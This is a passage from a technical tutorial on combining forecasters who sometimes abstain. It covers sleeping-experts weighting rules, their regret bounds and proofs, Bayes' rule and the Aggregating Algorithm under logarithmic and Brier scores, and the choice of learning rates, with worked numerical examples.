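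The regret form also handles forecasters who join late. A forecaster who arrives in round 500 counts as having slept through the first 499, so their regret is zero and they enter with weight $e^0 = 1$. Mourtada and Maillard show that the user doesn't need to know how many forecasters will eventually join. With exp-concave losses and equal prior weights, the regret against each forecaster is at most $(\ln M)/\eta$, where $M$ is the number that have joined so far. This works for exponential weights, but not for rules that pass weight between forecasters, because those would have to store weights for forecasters who haven't arrived yet.

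### The specialist rule

Freund and colleagues' method treats the awake forecasters as if they were the only ones. All $N$ forecasters start with weight $w_{i,1} = 1/N$, and each round goes like this:

1. Forecast with the weighted average of those awake.
2. After the outcome, multiply each awake forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$.
3. Rescale the awake weights so that their sum is the same as before the round. Leave the sleepers' weights unchanged.

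Write $\ell_{i,t}$ for forecaster $i$'s loss in the round, and $v_k$ for forecaster $k$'s share of the awake weight before the update. Steps 2 and 3 together then give each awake forecaster the new weight

$$w_{i,t+1} = \frac{w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}}}{S_t}, \qquad S_t = \sum_{k \in E_t} v_k\,e^{-\eta \ell_{k,t}}.$$

On the four-round table of losses, with $\eta = 1$, the weights are:

| | A | B | C |
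|---|---|---|---|
| Entering round 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Entering round 2 | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.333 |
| Entering round 3 | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.333 |
| Entering round 4 | 0.350 | 0.284 | 0.366 |
| After round 4 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.355 |

In round 1, A and B have a combined weight of 0.667. Their multipliers are $e^{-0.1} = 0.905$ and $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$, so A gets 52.5% of the 0.667, which is 0.350, and B gets the rest. In round 2 their losses are equal, so nothing changes. In round 3 A sleeps and keeps its 0.350, while B and C have a combined weight of 0.650. Multiplying their weights by $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-0.3}$ gives 0.192 and 0.247, and scaling these back up to a total of 0.650 gives 0.284 and 0.366.

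C enters round 4 with the largest weight, even though its average loss so far is 0.3 and A's is 0.1. C gained weight by beating B in a hard round, and A neither gained nor lost weight by abstaining from that round.

Learning doesn't help in so short a run. If we again take the combiner's loss to be the weighted average loss of the forecasters awake, its total is 0.719, compared with 0.717 for equal weights. B had the lowest loss in round 4, just after the rule had cut its weight.

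### The bounds and a proof

Devaine and colleagues prove a bound for each rule, for any bounded convex loss. The regret-weighted rule satisfies

$$\max_i R_T(i) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2 T}{2},$$

where $L$ is the largest difference between the losses of two forecasters awake in the same round. The specialist rule satisfies

$$\max_i R_T(i) \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta L^2 T}{8},$$

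where all losses lie between 0 and $L$. With the best learning rates the bounds are $L\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ and $L\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, so for the same $L$ the specialist rule's bound is half as large. That doesn't make it the better rule. When losses lie between 0 and $L$, the filling argument gives the regret-weighted rule the smaller bound too.

The proof for the specialist rule follows one forecaster's weight. In a round in which forecaster $j$ is awake, convexity and Hoeffding's lemma give

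$$\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) \le \sum_{i \in E_t} v_i\,\ell_{i,t} \le -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_{i \in E_t} v_i\,e^{-\eta \ell_{i,t}} + \frac{\eta L^2}{8}.$$

The sum inside this logarithm is $S_t$, the number by which the update divides. Solving the update for $S_t$ and substituting gives

$$\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \ell_{j,t} \le \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{w_{j,t+1}}{w_{j,t}} + \frac{\eta L^2}{8}.$$

So the combiner can do much worse than $j$ in a round only if $j$'s weight grows. Over the rounds in which $j$ was awake, the logarithms sum to $\ln(w_{j,T+1}/w_{j,1})$, because $j$'s weight doesn't change while it sleeps. The weight started at $1/N$ and can't exceed 1, so this sum is at most $\ln N$.

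In the four-round example, the regret against each forecaster is close to the logarithm of the ratio of its final weight to its initial weight. C's weight grew from 0.333 to 0.355, which gives a logarithm of 0.063, and the regret against C was 0.069. The logarithm and the regret are 0.019 and 0.022 for A, and −0.088 and −0.081 for B.

The sum adds $\eta L^2/8$ only for rounds in which $j$ was awake, so the proof gives a slightly stronger bound than the theorem. Suppose there are twelve forecasters and 1,000 rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. The best learning rate for the whole period is 0.141, which gives a bound of 35. For a forecaster awake in only 50 rounds, the proof gives $17.6 + 0.9 = 18.5$. That is still large, because a learning rate chosen for 1,000 rounds is too low for 50. A rate chosen for 50 rounds would lower the bound to 7.9, which is the reason to give each forecaster its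 own rate. Devaine and colleagues also tried a rule of that kind, but it performed no differently from the regret-weighted rule on their data.

### Where the two rules differ

The specialist rule never changes a sleeper's weight, but the regret-weighted rule can change a sleeper's share of the total because the awake forecasters' weights change. On day 2 of the temperature example, C is asleep and the outcome is 18. The combined forecast of 18.5 has a loss of 0.25, while A's loss is 1 and B's is 4. A and B both did worse than the combination, so they lose weight and C's share rises from 0.100 to 0.121.

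Mourtada and Maillard prove that, for exp-concave losses and a suitable learning rate, a sleeper's share never falls. Over a long absence it can rise a lot. Suppose the combined forecast beats each of ten regular forecasters by at least 0.26 squared degrees a day, which was its margin over the best forecaster in the French temperature study. After 100 days at $\eta = 0.1$, each regular forecaster has a weight of at most $e^{-2.6} = 0.074$, while a forecaster that slept throughout still has a weight of 1. On the day it wakes, it gets more than half of the total weight despite having no record, whereas the specialist rule would give it one eleventh.

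The guarantee holds either way, since a bad newcomer soon loses its weight, but a forecasting office may not want to risk the newcomer's errors until then. Devaine and colleagues noted that in practice the two rules were often similarly accurate but had very different weights, and this drift may partly explain the difference in weights. Under the logarithmic loss with $\eta = 1$ there is no drift, and the two rules coincide with Bayesian updating.

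### Forecasters that sleep by design

Freund and colleagues also use abstention to save computation. In text classification, for instance, each word can have its own forecaster, which is awake only when the word appears. With a vocabulary of around 100,000 words, the program updates only the weights for the words in the current article.

Their simplest example predicts a sequence of yes/no outcomes from the last few, such as tomorrow's rain from the last three days. Three days have eight possible patterns, and a rule chooses "rain" or "dry" for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. We can weight 16 forecasters instead, one for each combination of a pattern and a prediction. Each is awake only after its own pattern, so only two are awake on any day.

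Each of the 256 rules is then equivalent to eight forecasters taking turns, like the four seasonal specialists, so the guarantee against mixtures applies to the rule's total loss. The bound is the same as if each of the 256 rules had its own weight, because $8 \ln 2 = \ln 256$. With five days of history, 64 forecasters replace more than four billion rules.

### Competing with the average forecast

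So far the guarantee covers only mixtures scored by their average loss, not by the loss of their average forecast. Suppose P always forecasts 1 degree too high and Q always 2 degrees too low. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, so exponential weights moves nearly all the weight to P and ends up with a loss near 1 in every round, although averaging the forecasts with weight 2/3 on P and 1/3 on Q would give zero loss.

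The gradient trick deals with this by replacing the weighting rule's loss $\ell(x_{i,t}, y_t)$ with $g_t x_{i,t}$, where $g_t$ is the slope of $\ell$ at the combined forecast $\hat y_t$. For squared error, $g_t = 2(\hat y_t - y_t)$. If the combined forecast was too low, the slope is negative and higher forecasts have smaller losses, even those that were too high. With equal weights on P and Q, the combined forecast is half a degree too low, so weight moves to P. If P's weight goes past two thirds, the combined forecast becomes too high and weight moves back to Q.

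The guarantee follows from the fact that a convex function lies above its tangents, so for any forecast $z$,

$$\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \ell(z, y_t) \le g_t\,(\hat y_t - z).$$

Let $z$ be the average forecast of a mixture $u$, with score $\hat\ell_t(u)$. The right side is then the mixture's average of $g_t(\hat y_t - x_{i,t})$ over its awake members. Multiplying by the awake weight $u(E_t)$ and summing over rounds gives

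$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(E_t)\big[\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \hat\ell_t(u)\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} g_t\,(\hat y_t - x_{i,t}).$$

The inner sum is the regret against forecaster $i$ on the slope losses, counted over the rounds when $i$ is awake. Both rules keep it small. If every slope loss is at most $G$ in absolute value, Devaine and colleagues bound this regret by $(\ln N)/\eta + \eta G^2 T/2$ for the specialist rule and $(\ln N)/\eta + 2\eta G^2 T$ for the regret-weighted rule.

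Slope losses vary more than the original losses. With errors of at most 10 degrees, squared errors lie between 0 and 100. The slope can reach 20 and two forecasts can be 20 degrees apart, so slope losses within one round can differ by 400, and the bound is four times as large. Using slope losses still seems worthwhile in practice, since in Devaine and colleagues' electricity data it always improved the rule they applied it to.

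It also stops sleeping forecasters from gaining weight under the regret-weighted rule. With slope losses, the awake forecasters' weighted average regret in each round is zero, so they can't all lose weight.

### Partial attendance

A forecaster may want to say "18 degrees, but I'm not sure". Pfitzner and colleagues trace this extension to Blum and Yishay Mansour, who in 2007 let forecasters be partly awake. Each forecaster reports a confidence $I_{i,t}$ between 0 (asleep) and 1 (fully awake), and regret counts each round in proportion:

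$$R_T(i) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_{i,t}\,\big[\ell(\hat y_t, y_t) - \ell(x_{i,t}, y_t)\big].$$

*A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) extends the filling rule to confidences $I_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1. The combiner multiplies each forecaster's weight by its confidence before averaging. It then assigns the forecaster a blended loss, made up of a share $I_{i,t}$ of the forecaster's own loss and a share $1 - I_{i,t}$ of the combiner's. Ordinary regret on the blended losses equals the confidence-weighted regret, so the ordinary bounds also apply to the confidence-weighted regret.

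For example, forecasters A and B have equal weights. A forecasts 17 with confidence 1, and B forecasts 20 with confidence 0.5. Their shares are two thirds and one third, so the combined forecast is 18. If the outcome is 17, B's own loss is 9 and the combiner's is 1, so B's blended loss is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.

Low confidence weakens the guarantee. If a forecaster reports a confidence of 0.1 in every round, the bound limits only a tenth of the regret against it, so the full regret could be ten times the bound. Pfitzner and colleagues mention partial attendance, but each of their temperature forecasts is either awake or asleep.

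### Mistakes in practice

The proof only works if a sleeper's weight carries over from one awake spell to the next, but it is easy to reset the weight by mistake. A program may store zero because the sleeper contributes nothing to today's forecast. Multiplying zero by later updates still gives zero, so that forecaster never comes back. Resetting the weight to $1/N$ is less drastic, but it throws away the forecaster's record. If there are twelve forecasters and one goes to sleep with half the weight, this reset adds $(\ln 6)/\eta$ to the bound, or about 12.7 at the learning rate of 0.141 used above. For a forecaster that sleeps every weekend, this could happen 52 times a year.

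Another mistake is to save the awake forecasters' shares of the forecast as their new weights. After round 1 of the four-round table, A and B would have weights of 0.525 and 0.475, while C would keep its 0.333. The weights would then total 1.333, so C's share would fall from a third to a quarter because it slept.

Scoring an absence as zero loss has the opposite effect. It happens if a program multiplies the awake weights by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$ and forgets to rescale them:

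| Weights entering round 4 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist rule | 0.350 | 0.284 | 0.366 |
| Regret-weighted rule | 0.349 | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Zero loss for absence | 0.408 | 0.224 | 0.369 |

A now has the largest weight because it abstained in the hardest round, and B, the only forecaster that never abstained, has lost the most. Assigning zero loss to a forecaster that abstains is harmless only if the combiner is also assigned zero loss for that round when the two are compared, as in Chernov and Vovk's version.

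If nobody is awake, both rules divide by zero, and the filling equation becomes $\hat y_t = \hat y_t$, which any forecast satisfies. Devaine and colleagues assume that someone is always awake. Chernov and Vovk allow any forecast in such a round. The choice doesn't affect any awake-round regret, so an office that still has to publish a number can't use regret to choose it.

A simple solution is to add a fallback forecaster that never sleeps, such as the average for the time of year. Going from eleven forecasters to twelve adds only $0.09/\eta$ to the bound, and the combined forecast then has a guarantee against the fallback over every round. The fallback also helps when the only other forecaster awake is a bad one. A bad forecaster with a weight of 0.001 would determine the whole forecast if it were alone, but its share would be only half a percent alongside a fallback with a weight of 0.2.

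## Combining probabilities under the logarithmic and Brier scores

For temperatures, the filling rule kept regret under squared error below a constant, but with eleven forecasters that constant was about 480 squared degrees. The constants are far smaller when the forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain. With twenty forecasters, they are about 3.0 under the logarithmic score and 1.5 under the Brier score, regardless of how long the record is or which forecasters abstain.

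### Two scores for a probability

Let $y_t$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_{i,t}$ be the probability that forecaster $i$ gives to it. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\ell(x,1) = -\ln x, \qquad \ell(x,0) = -\ln(1-x).$$

The Brier score is the squared error $(x-y)^2$. For both, lower is better.

| Forecast | Log score, event happens | Log score, it doesn't | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, it doesn't |
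|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

Brier's original 1950 score adds up the squared errors over all outcomes. For a yes/no event, this counts the same error twice, so the score runs from 0 to 2 and every regret bound doubles. Some papers use this version and others count the error once, so their numbers can be compared only after converting them to the same scale.

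Both scores are proper, which means forecasters expect the lowest loss when they report what they believe. Absolute error is not proper. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects an absolute error of 0.42 after saying 0.7, but only 0.3 after saying 1.

### Bayes' rule with sleepers

Under the logarithmic score with a learning rate of 1, the multiplier $e^{-\text{loss}}$ is just the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The specialist rule then becomes a version of Bayes' rule, which Freund and colleagues call SBayes. Write $w_{i,t}$ for forecaster $i$'s weight entering round $t$, starting from the prior weight $p_i$. The combined forecast $\hat y_t$ is the weighted average of the awake forecasts. If the event happens, each awake forecaster's new weight is

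$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\,\frac{x_{i,t}}{\hat y_t},$$

and if it doesn't, the fraction is $(1-x_{i,t})/(1-\hat y_t)$. Sleepers keep their weights.

Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of 1/3. A says 0.8, B says 0.6 and C sleeps, so the combined forecast is 0.7. Then the event happens:

| | Weight before | Forecast | Multiplier | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.8/0.7 = 1.143 | 0.381 |
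| B | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.333 | asleep | 1 | 0.333 |

The weights still add up to 1. If the event had not happened, A's weight would have dropped to 0.222 and B's risen to 0.444.

Recording C's abstention as a forecast of 0.5 would treat it as a definite claim. The combined forecast would have been 0.633, and C's weight would have fallen to 0.263. The AI Alignment Forum post *a simple explanation of incomplete models* gives an example of the harm this can do. Joe predicts the odd-numbered flips of a magician's coin well, and Carl knows that the even-numbered flips always come up heads. If Joe forecasts 50:50 on even flips and Carl forecasts 50:50 on odd ones, Carl's weight relative to Joe's doubles with every even flip. After ten even flips it has grown about a thousandfold, and the combination gives Joe almost no weight on the flips he predicts well.

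### The proof by relative entropy

The loss bound for this rule is the guarantee against mixtures given earlier, and the proof is short. Choose any mixture with weights $u_i$ and track how far the combiner's weights are from it. The measure of distance is relative entropy:

$$\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \ln\frac{u_i}{w_i},$$

where forecasters with $u_i = 0$ contribute nothing. It is zero when the two sets of weights agree and positive otherwise.

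1. The mixture $u$ stays fixed while the combiner's weights change, so the terms in $\ln u_i$ cancel when we compare two consecutive rounds:
$$\mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w_t) - \mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,w_{t+1}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \ln\frac{w_{i,t+1}}{w_{i,t}}.$$
2. A sleeper's weight doesn't change, so its logarithm is zero. If the event happens, an awake forecaster's ratio is $x_{i,t}/\hat y_t$, and the right side becomes $\sum_{i \in E_t} u_i \ln(x_{i,t}/\hat y_t)$.
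3. Since $-\ln x_{i,t}$ is the forecaster's loss and $-\ln \hat y_t$ is the combiner's, this sum equals
$$\sum_{i \in E_t} u_i\,\big[\ell(\hat y_t,y_t) - \ell(x_{i,t},y_t)\big].$$
The same holds if the event doesn't happen, with $1-x_{i,t}$ and $1-\hat y_t$ in place of $x_{i,t}$ and $\hat y_t$.
4. Add up all the rounds. On the left, everything cancels except the first and last distances, and the last one can't be negative. So
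$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i \in E_t} u_i\,\big[\ell(\hat y_t,y_t) - \ell(x_{i,t},y_t)\big] \le \mathrm{RE}(u\,\|\,p).$$

Every step except the last is an exact equality. In the worked round, the distance between the mixture that puts all its weight on A and the combiner's weights falls from $\ln 3 = 1.099$ to $\ln(1/0.381) = 0.965$, a drop of 0.134. The combiner's loss was 0.357 and A's was 0.223, which also differ by 0.134. Whenever the combiner's loss exceeds A's, this distance shrinks by exactly the difference in loss, and it cannot fall below zero.

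For a single forecaster with equal prior weights, the bound is $R_T(i) \le \ln N$, which is 3.00 for $N = 20$. Logarithmic losses add up to the negative logarithm of a product of probabilities. So with $N = 20$, over the rounds in which forecaster $i$ was awake, the combiner gave the whole sequence of outcomes at least a twentieth of the probability that $i$ gave it.

The mixture can also be spread over several good forecasters, which gives a smaller bound against a weaker benchmark. *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2014) uses this to compare the combiner with the best fraction of the forecasters. With a thousand forecasters who never abstain, the combiner's total loss exceeds the average total loss of the best hundred by at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. The bound against the single best forecaster is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$.

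### Why some losses set their own learning rate

The general bound for exponential weights has a second term, $\eta L^2T/8$, which grows with the number of rounds. It comes from Hoeffding's lemma, and for some losses we don't need that lemma. Let $v_i$ be forecaster $i$'s share of the awake weight, and define for each possible outcome $y$ the target loss

$$m_t(y) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_{i \in E_t} v_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(x_{i,t},y)}.$$

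A loss is $\eta$-mixable if, for any experts' forecasts and any shares, there is a single forecast whose loss is at most $m_t(y)$ for every outcome $y$. Volodya Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm runs exponential weights and issues such a forecast. The second term of the bound then disappears, leaving $R_T(i) \le (\ln N)/\eta$.

Raising $\eta$ never worsens that bound, so the best learning rate is the highest one at which the loss is still mixable. This rate is 1 for the logarithmic score and 2 for the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale. It depends only on the loss function, so the user doesn't have to guess the length of the record or tune anything.

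For the logarithmic score with $\eta = 1$, the target for an event that happens is $-\ln \sum_i v_i x_{i,t}$, which is exactly the loss of the weighted average. For the Brier score, two equally weighted forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 illustrate why $\eta$ cannot exceed 2. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 under either outcome, and any other forecast has a larger loss under one of them. At $\eta = 2$ the target is 0.2501 for both outcomes by symmetry, so 0.5 meets it. At $\eta = 2.5$ the target falls to 0.2476, which no forecast can meet for both outcomes.

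| Score and method | Learning rate | Bound | Bound for $N = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, weighted average | 1 | $\ln N$ | 3.00 |
| Brier (0 to 1), best forecast | 2 | $(\ln N)/2$ | 1.50 |
| Brier (0 to 2), best forecast | 1 | $\ln N$ | 3.00 |
| Brier (0 to 1), weighted average | 1/2 | $2\ln N$ | 5.99 |

For comparison, the general $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ bound for losses between 0 and 1 is 38.7 after 1,000 rounds and 122 after 10,000.

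The last row of the table uses exp-concavity, which requires the weighted average to meet the target. Mixability is a weaker condition, as *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) notes, because it only requires that some forecast meets the target. It allows a learning rate four times as high.

The constants can't be improved, because no method can guarantee less than $(\ln N)/\eta$ for the highest mixable $\eta$. Chris Watkins's proof of this appears in Vovk and Zhdanov's *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (2007). No constant bound is possible for a loss that isn't mixable at any rate. The zero-one loss, which counts wrong yes/no calls, is one such loss, according to *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026), and it needs a learning rate chosen in some other way.

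### The substitution step for the Brier score

At $\eta = 2$ the weighted average can miss the Brier target, so the combiner has to compute a different forecast. Vovk and Zhdanov derive the formula for any number of outcomes. For a yes/no event on the 0-to-1 scale it reduces to

$$\hat y_t = \frac12 + \frac{m_t(0) - m_t(1)}{2}.$$

In the worked round, A's 0.8 and B's 0.6 have equal shares. The targets are $m(1) = 0.0964$ and $m(0) = 0.4807$, so the combined forecast is 0.692. Its loss is 0.0948 if the event happens and 0.4790 if it doesn't, both within the targets. The plain average of 0.7 would have a loss of 0.49 if the event didn't happen, which is above the target of 0.4807. The correction from the plain average is larger when the forecasts are further apart. For 0.99 and 0.5 with equal shares, the formula gives 0.691, compared with an average of 0.745.

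Chernov and Vovk showed that the same step works when forecasters sleep. The weights are those of the regret-weighted rule, starting from the prior weights $p_i$, so each round multiplies an awake forecaster's weight by $e^{\eta[\ell(\hat y_t,y_t) - \ell(x_{i,t},y_t)]}$. Only the forecast is new: the combiner applies the substitution formula to the awake forecasters' shares $v_i$. Meeting the target means that $e^{-\eta\,\ell(\hat y_t,y_t)}$ is at least $\sum_{i \in E_t} v_i e^{-\eta\,\ell(x_{i,t},y_t)}$. Dividing by the left side gives

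$$\sum_{i \in E_t} v_i\,e^{\eta[\ell(\hat y_t,y_t) - \ell(x_{i,t},y_t)]} \le 1.$$

The sum is the factor by which the total awake weight changes, so that total never rises. Sleepers' weights stay put, and so all the weights together never exceed their starting total of 1. Forecaster $i$'s own weight after $T$ rounds is $p_i e^{\eta R_T(i)}$. Since this is at most 1,

$$R_T(i) \le \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

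In the worked round, the new Brier weights are 0.372 for A, 0.293 for B and 0.333 for C, which add up to 0.998.

This argument does not depend on the total number of rounds or the number in which $i$ was awake. With twenty equally weighted forecasters, the bound is 1.5 both for one who answers 50 questions out of 1,000 and for one who answers all of them. Per question, that is 0.03 for the forecaster who answers 50, which is still noticeable on the Brier scale, and 0.0015 for the one who answers all 1,000.

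### A test on bookmakers

Vovk and Zhdanov tested the method on betting odds, which they converted to probabilities by taking the inverses and rescaling them to add up to 1. The football data covered 6,473 English matches with three possible results and odds from eight bookmakers. The tennis data covered 10,087 matches and four bookmakers. For each method, they recorded the largest amount by which its total Brier loss, on the 0-to-2 scale, ever exceeded that of the best bookmaker so far.

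| Method | Football | Proven bound | Tennis | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregating Algorithm (with substitution) | 1.16 | 2.08 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Weighted average, learning rate 1 | 1.13 | none | 1.11 | none |
| Weighted average, rate with the best proven bound | 1.66 | 11.09 | 2.45 | 5.55 |
| Bayes' rule (built for the logarithmic score) | 1.06 | none | 4.65 | none |
| Plain average | 2.54 | none | 3.79 | none |
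| Following the current leader | 2.80 | none | 1.56 | none |

The learning rate mattered more than the substitution step. A weighted average at rate 1 did slightly better than the Aggregating Algorithm in both sports, though it has no guarantee. Bayes' rule was the best method for football but the worst for tennis, which is a good reason to update the weights with the same score used to judge the forecasts. All these differences are tiny over thousands of matches. No bookmaker in the test abstained, so the results don't show how the methods compare when forecasts are missing.

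### Satisfying several scores at once

Chernov and Vovk proved their result using defensive forecasting instead of the substitution formula. For each forecaster $i$, let $Q_i = e^{\eta R(i)}$, where $R(i)$ is the regret so far over the rounds when $i$ was awake, and let $Q$ be the average of the $Q_i$, which starts at 1. If the combiner can always choose a probability $q$ such that $Q$ doesn't rise whatever the outcome, then each $Q_i$ is always at most $N$, so the regret is at most $(\ln N)/\eta$.

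To see that such a $q$ exists, let $a(q)$ be the change in $Q$ if the event happens and $b(q)$ the change if it doesn't. Chernov and Vovk prove that for proper, mixable losses

$$q\,a(q) + (1-q)\,b(q) \le 0 \quad\text{for every } q.$$

In other words, if $q$ were the true chance of the event, $Q$ would not rise on average. Setting $q = 0$ shows that $b(0) \le 0$, so a forecast of 0 works unless $a(0)$ is positive. Likewise, $a(1) \le 0$, so a forecast of 1 works unless $b(1)$ is positive. If both fail, $a - b$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point $a$ and $b$ both equal their weighted average, which isn't positive, so that forecast works. Bisection can find it numerically. For the Brier score alone, the substitution formula gives the forecast.

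The forecasters can have different loss functions, as long as each is proper and mixable. So we can list every forecaster twice, once with each score, and get a bound under both without deciding which score matters. With twenty forecasters, this raises the bounds only modestly, from 3.00 to $\ln 40 = 3.69$ under the logarithmic score and from 1.50 to 1.84 under the Brier score.

Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, study regret under infinitely many scores at once, with forecasters that never abstain. For all mixable proper losses together, the best possible regret grows like $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the class is widened to all bounded proper losses, even two forecasters are enough to force a regret of at least $T/12$ under some loss in the class. They also give a single method that keeps the constant regret bounds for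 the logarithmic and Brier scores while achieving the $T^{1/3}$ rate for every other mixable proper loss.

### Forecasts of 0 and 1

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives probability 0 to an event that then happens has an infinite loss. Bayes' rule then sets that forecaster's weight to zero permanently, even if the forecaster had been right a thousand times before rounding 0.3% down to zero. If that forecaster was the only one awake, the combined forecast is also 0, so the combiner's loss is infinite and the update divides zero by zero. The bound still holds, but only because both losses are infinite.

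The usual fix is to clip the forecasts, for instance to between 0.01 and 0.99. If $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability allowed, clipping raises a forecaster's loss by at most $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ per round, which is about $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a forecaster who is always certain and always right loses about 10 points over 1,000 rounds, more than three times the regret bound of 3.0 for twenty forecasters. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the same forecaster loses only about 1 point, but a single wrong certainty adds a loss of 6.9 instead of 4.6. An office whose forecasters often give a probability of zero has to weigh these two losses against each other.

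The Brier score penalizes a wrong certainty less than the logarithmic score does. A forecaster who is certain and wrong incurs a loss of 1, and the update multiplies the forecaster's weight by at least $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, so the forecaster can recover.

### Unequal prior weights and infinite sets

Prior weights need not be equal. A forecaster with a prior weight of 0.01 has a bound of $\ln 100 = 4.6$ under the logarithmic score and 2.3 under the Brier score. Since the weights must add up to 1, a tighter bound for one forecaster means a looser bound for others. An infinite list of positive weights can also add up to 1, so the combiner can have infinitely many forecasters and a finite bound for each.

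Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, does this with computer programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. The programs are primitive recursive, which roughly means that the length of every loop is fixed before it starts, so they always finish. Program number $e$, counting from 0, has prior weight $1/((e+1)(e+2))$ and sleeps until round $e(e+1)/2$. The weights add up to 1, and only a hundred programs are awake by round 5,000. Under the logarithmic score, the regret bound for the hundredth program would be $\ln(100 \times 101) \approx 9.2$. Leshem instead counts expected errors, which isn't a mixable loss, so the regret grows, though more slowly than the number of rounds. The combination competes with every primitive recursive program, and Leshem proves that no primitive recursive program could do the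 same.

Solomonoff induction goes further and mixes all computable probability models, though no computer can run it. Each extra bit in a model's shortest description roughly halves its prior weight, which adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the bound. In another Alignment Forum post, Chiang and Wyeth ask whether such a mixture also competes with models that take turns, each awake for its own stretch of the sequence. They argue that the ordinary version competes with them only weakly. This is because a computer can only approximate the ordinary models' round-by-round probabilities, without ever knowing how close it is, so stitching two of them together can produce a model that is not in the mixture (*a simple explanation of incomplete models*).

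A variant called reflective oracle Solomonoff induction lets each model consult an idealized oracle about the mixture that contains it. A model can then sleep by predicting whatever the mixture predicts, which is the filling rule. For this variant, Chiang and Wyeth show that on any sequence the mixture's total logarithmic loss is at most the sum of the models' losses over their own stretches, plus a term for the length of describing the models and the switching times. They have not proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction violates this bound.

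## Setting learning rates, one for each forecaster

The constant bounds for probabilities hold only for losses that determine the learning rate. Absolute error doesn't determine the rate, and neither do the slope losses that let a combiner compete with the best average forecast. For these losses the user has to choose a rate, and the best choice depends on how often a forecaster is awake.

The specialist rule illustrates the problem. Its proof bounds the regret against a forecaster awake in $n$ rounds by $(\ln N)/\eta + \eta n/8$, so a rate tuned for the whole record is too low for a forecaster that is rarely awake. With 20 forecasters, 1,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, three rates compare as follows:

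| Learning rate | Bound if awake for all 1,000 rounds | Bound if awake for 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.155 (best for 1,000 rounds) | 38.7 | 20.3 |
| 0.327 (in between) | 50.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.692 (best for 50 rounds) | 90.9 | 8.7 |

A rate that is $c$ times too high or too low multiplies the lowest possible bound by $(c + 1/c)/2$. The compromise rate is about 2.1 times too high for one forecaster and 2.1 times too low for the other, so both bounds are 29% above their minimum. An office could accept that, but to find the compromise it would have to know in advance how many questions each forecaster will answer. The excess also grows as those numbers move further apart. If one forecaster answers 10 questions and another answers 100,000, the best compromise makes both bounds about five times their minimum.

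The goal is therefore a bound of order $\sqrt{n \ln N}$ for every forecaster at once, where $n$ is the number of rounds that forecaster is awake. For 50 awake rounds, this is about 12.

### Choosing the rate by past performance

The simplest remedy is to try many rates. Devaine and colleagues run a copy of the weighting rule for each rate on a fixed list, and in each round issue the forecast of the copy with the smallest total loss so far. They credit the method to Vivien Mallet. They use two lists, one with the nine powers of ten from $10^{-8}$ to 1 and one with 25 rates over the same span. Neighbouring rates on the longer list differ by a factor of at most 2.5, so some rate on it is within a factor of 1.6 of the best. Using that rate instead of the best one raises the bound by no more than 11%.

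They needed such a list because the rate that theory recommends did badly. In their Slovakian data, 35 forecasters predicted electricity demand for one hour of the day over 1,095 days, and demand never exceeded 1,020 megawatts. A squared error could thus be as large as $1020^2$, or about a million. With this maximum as $L$, the regret-weighted rule's formula $\sqrt{2\ln N/(L^2T)}$ gives a rate of about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. Errors that large never happened, and the best single forecaster had a typical error of only 30 megawatts, a squared error of about 900. At the recommended rate, a forecaster whose squared error was 100 higher every day for three years would still have 99% of the better forecaster's weight.

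On these data the list method came close to the best fixed rate chosen in hindsight, but Devaine and colleagues could offer no guarantee for it. Following whichever copy is ahead has the same weakness as following whichever forecaster is ahead, although copies with similar rates give similar forecasts, so switching to the wrong copy does little harm. Combining the copies with exponential weights would give a guarantee, but that second layer has its own learning rate. With either method, all forecasters still share one rate.

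### A fixed rate for each forecaster

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour gave each forecaster its own rate $\eta_i$ in 2007. In their rule, an awake forecaster's share of the forecast is proportional to $(1 - e^{-\eta_i})\,w_i$, where $w_i$ is its weight. After the outcome, the weight changes by the factor

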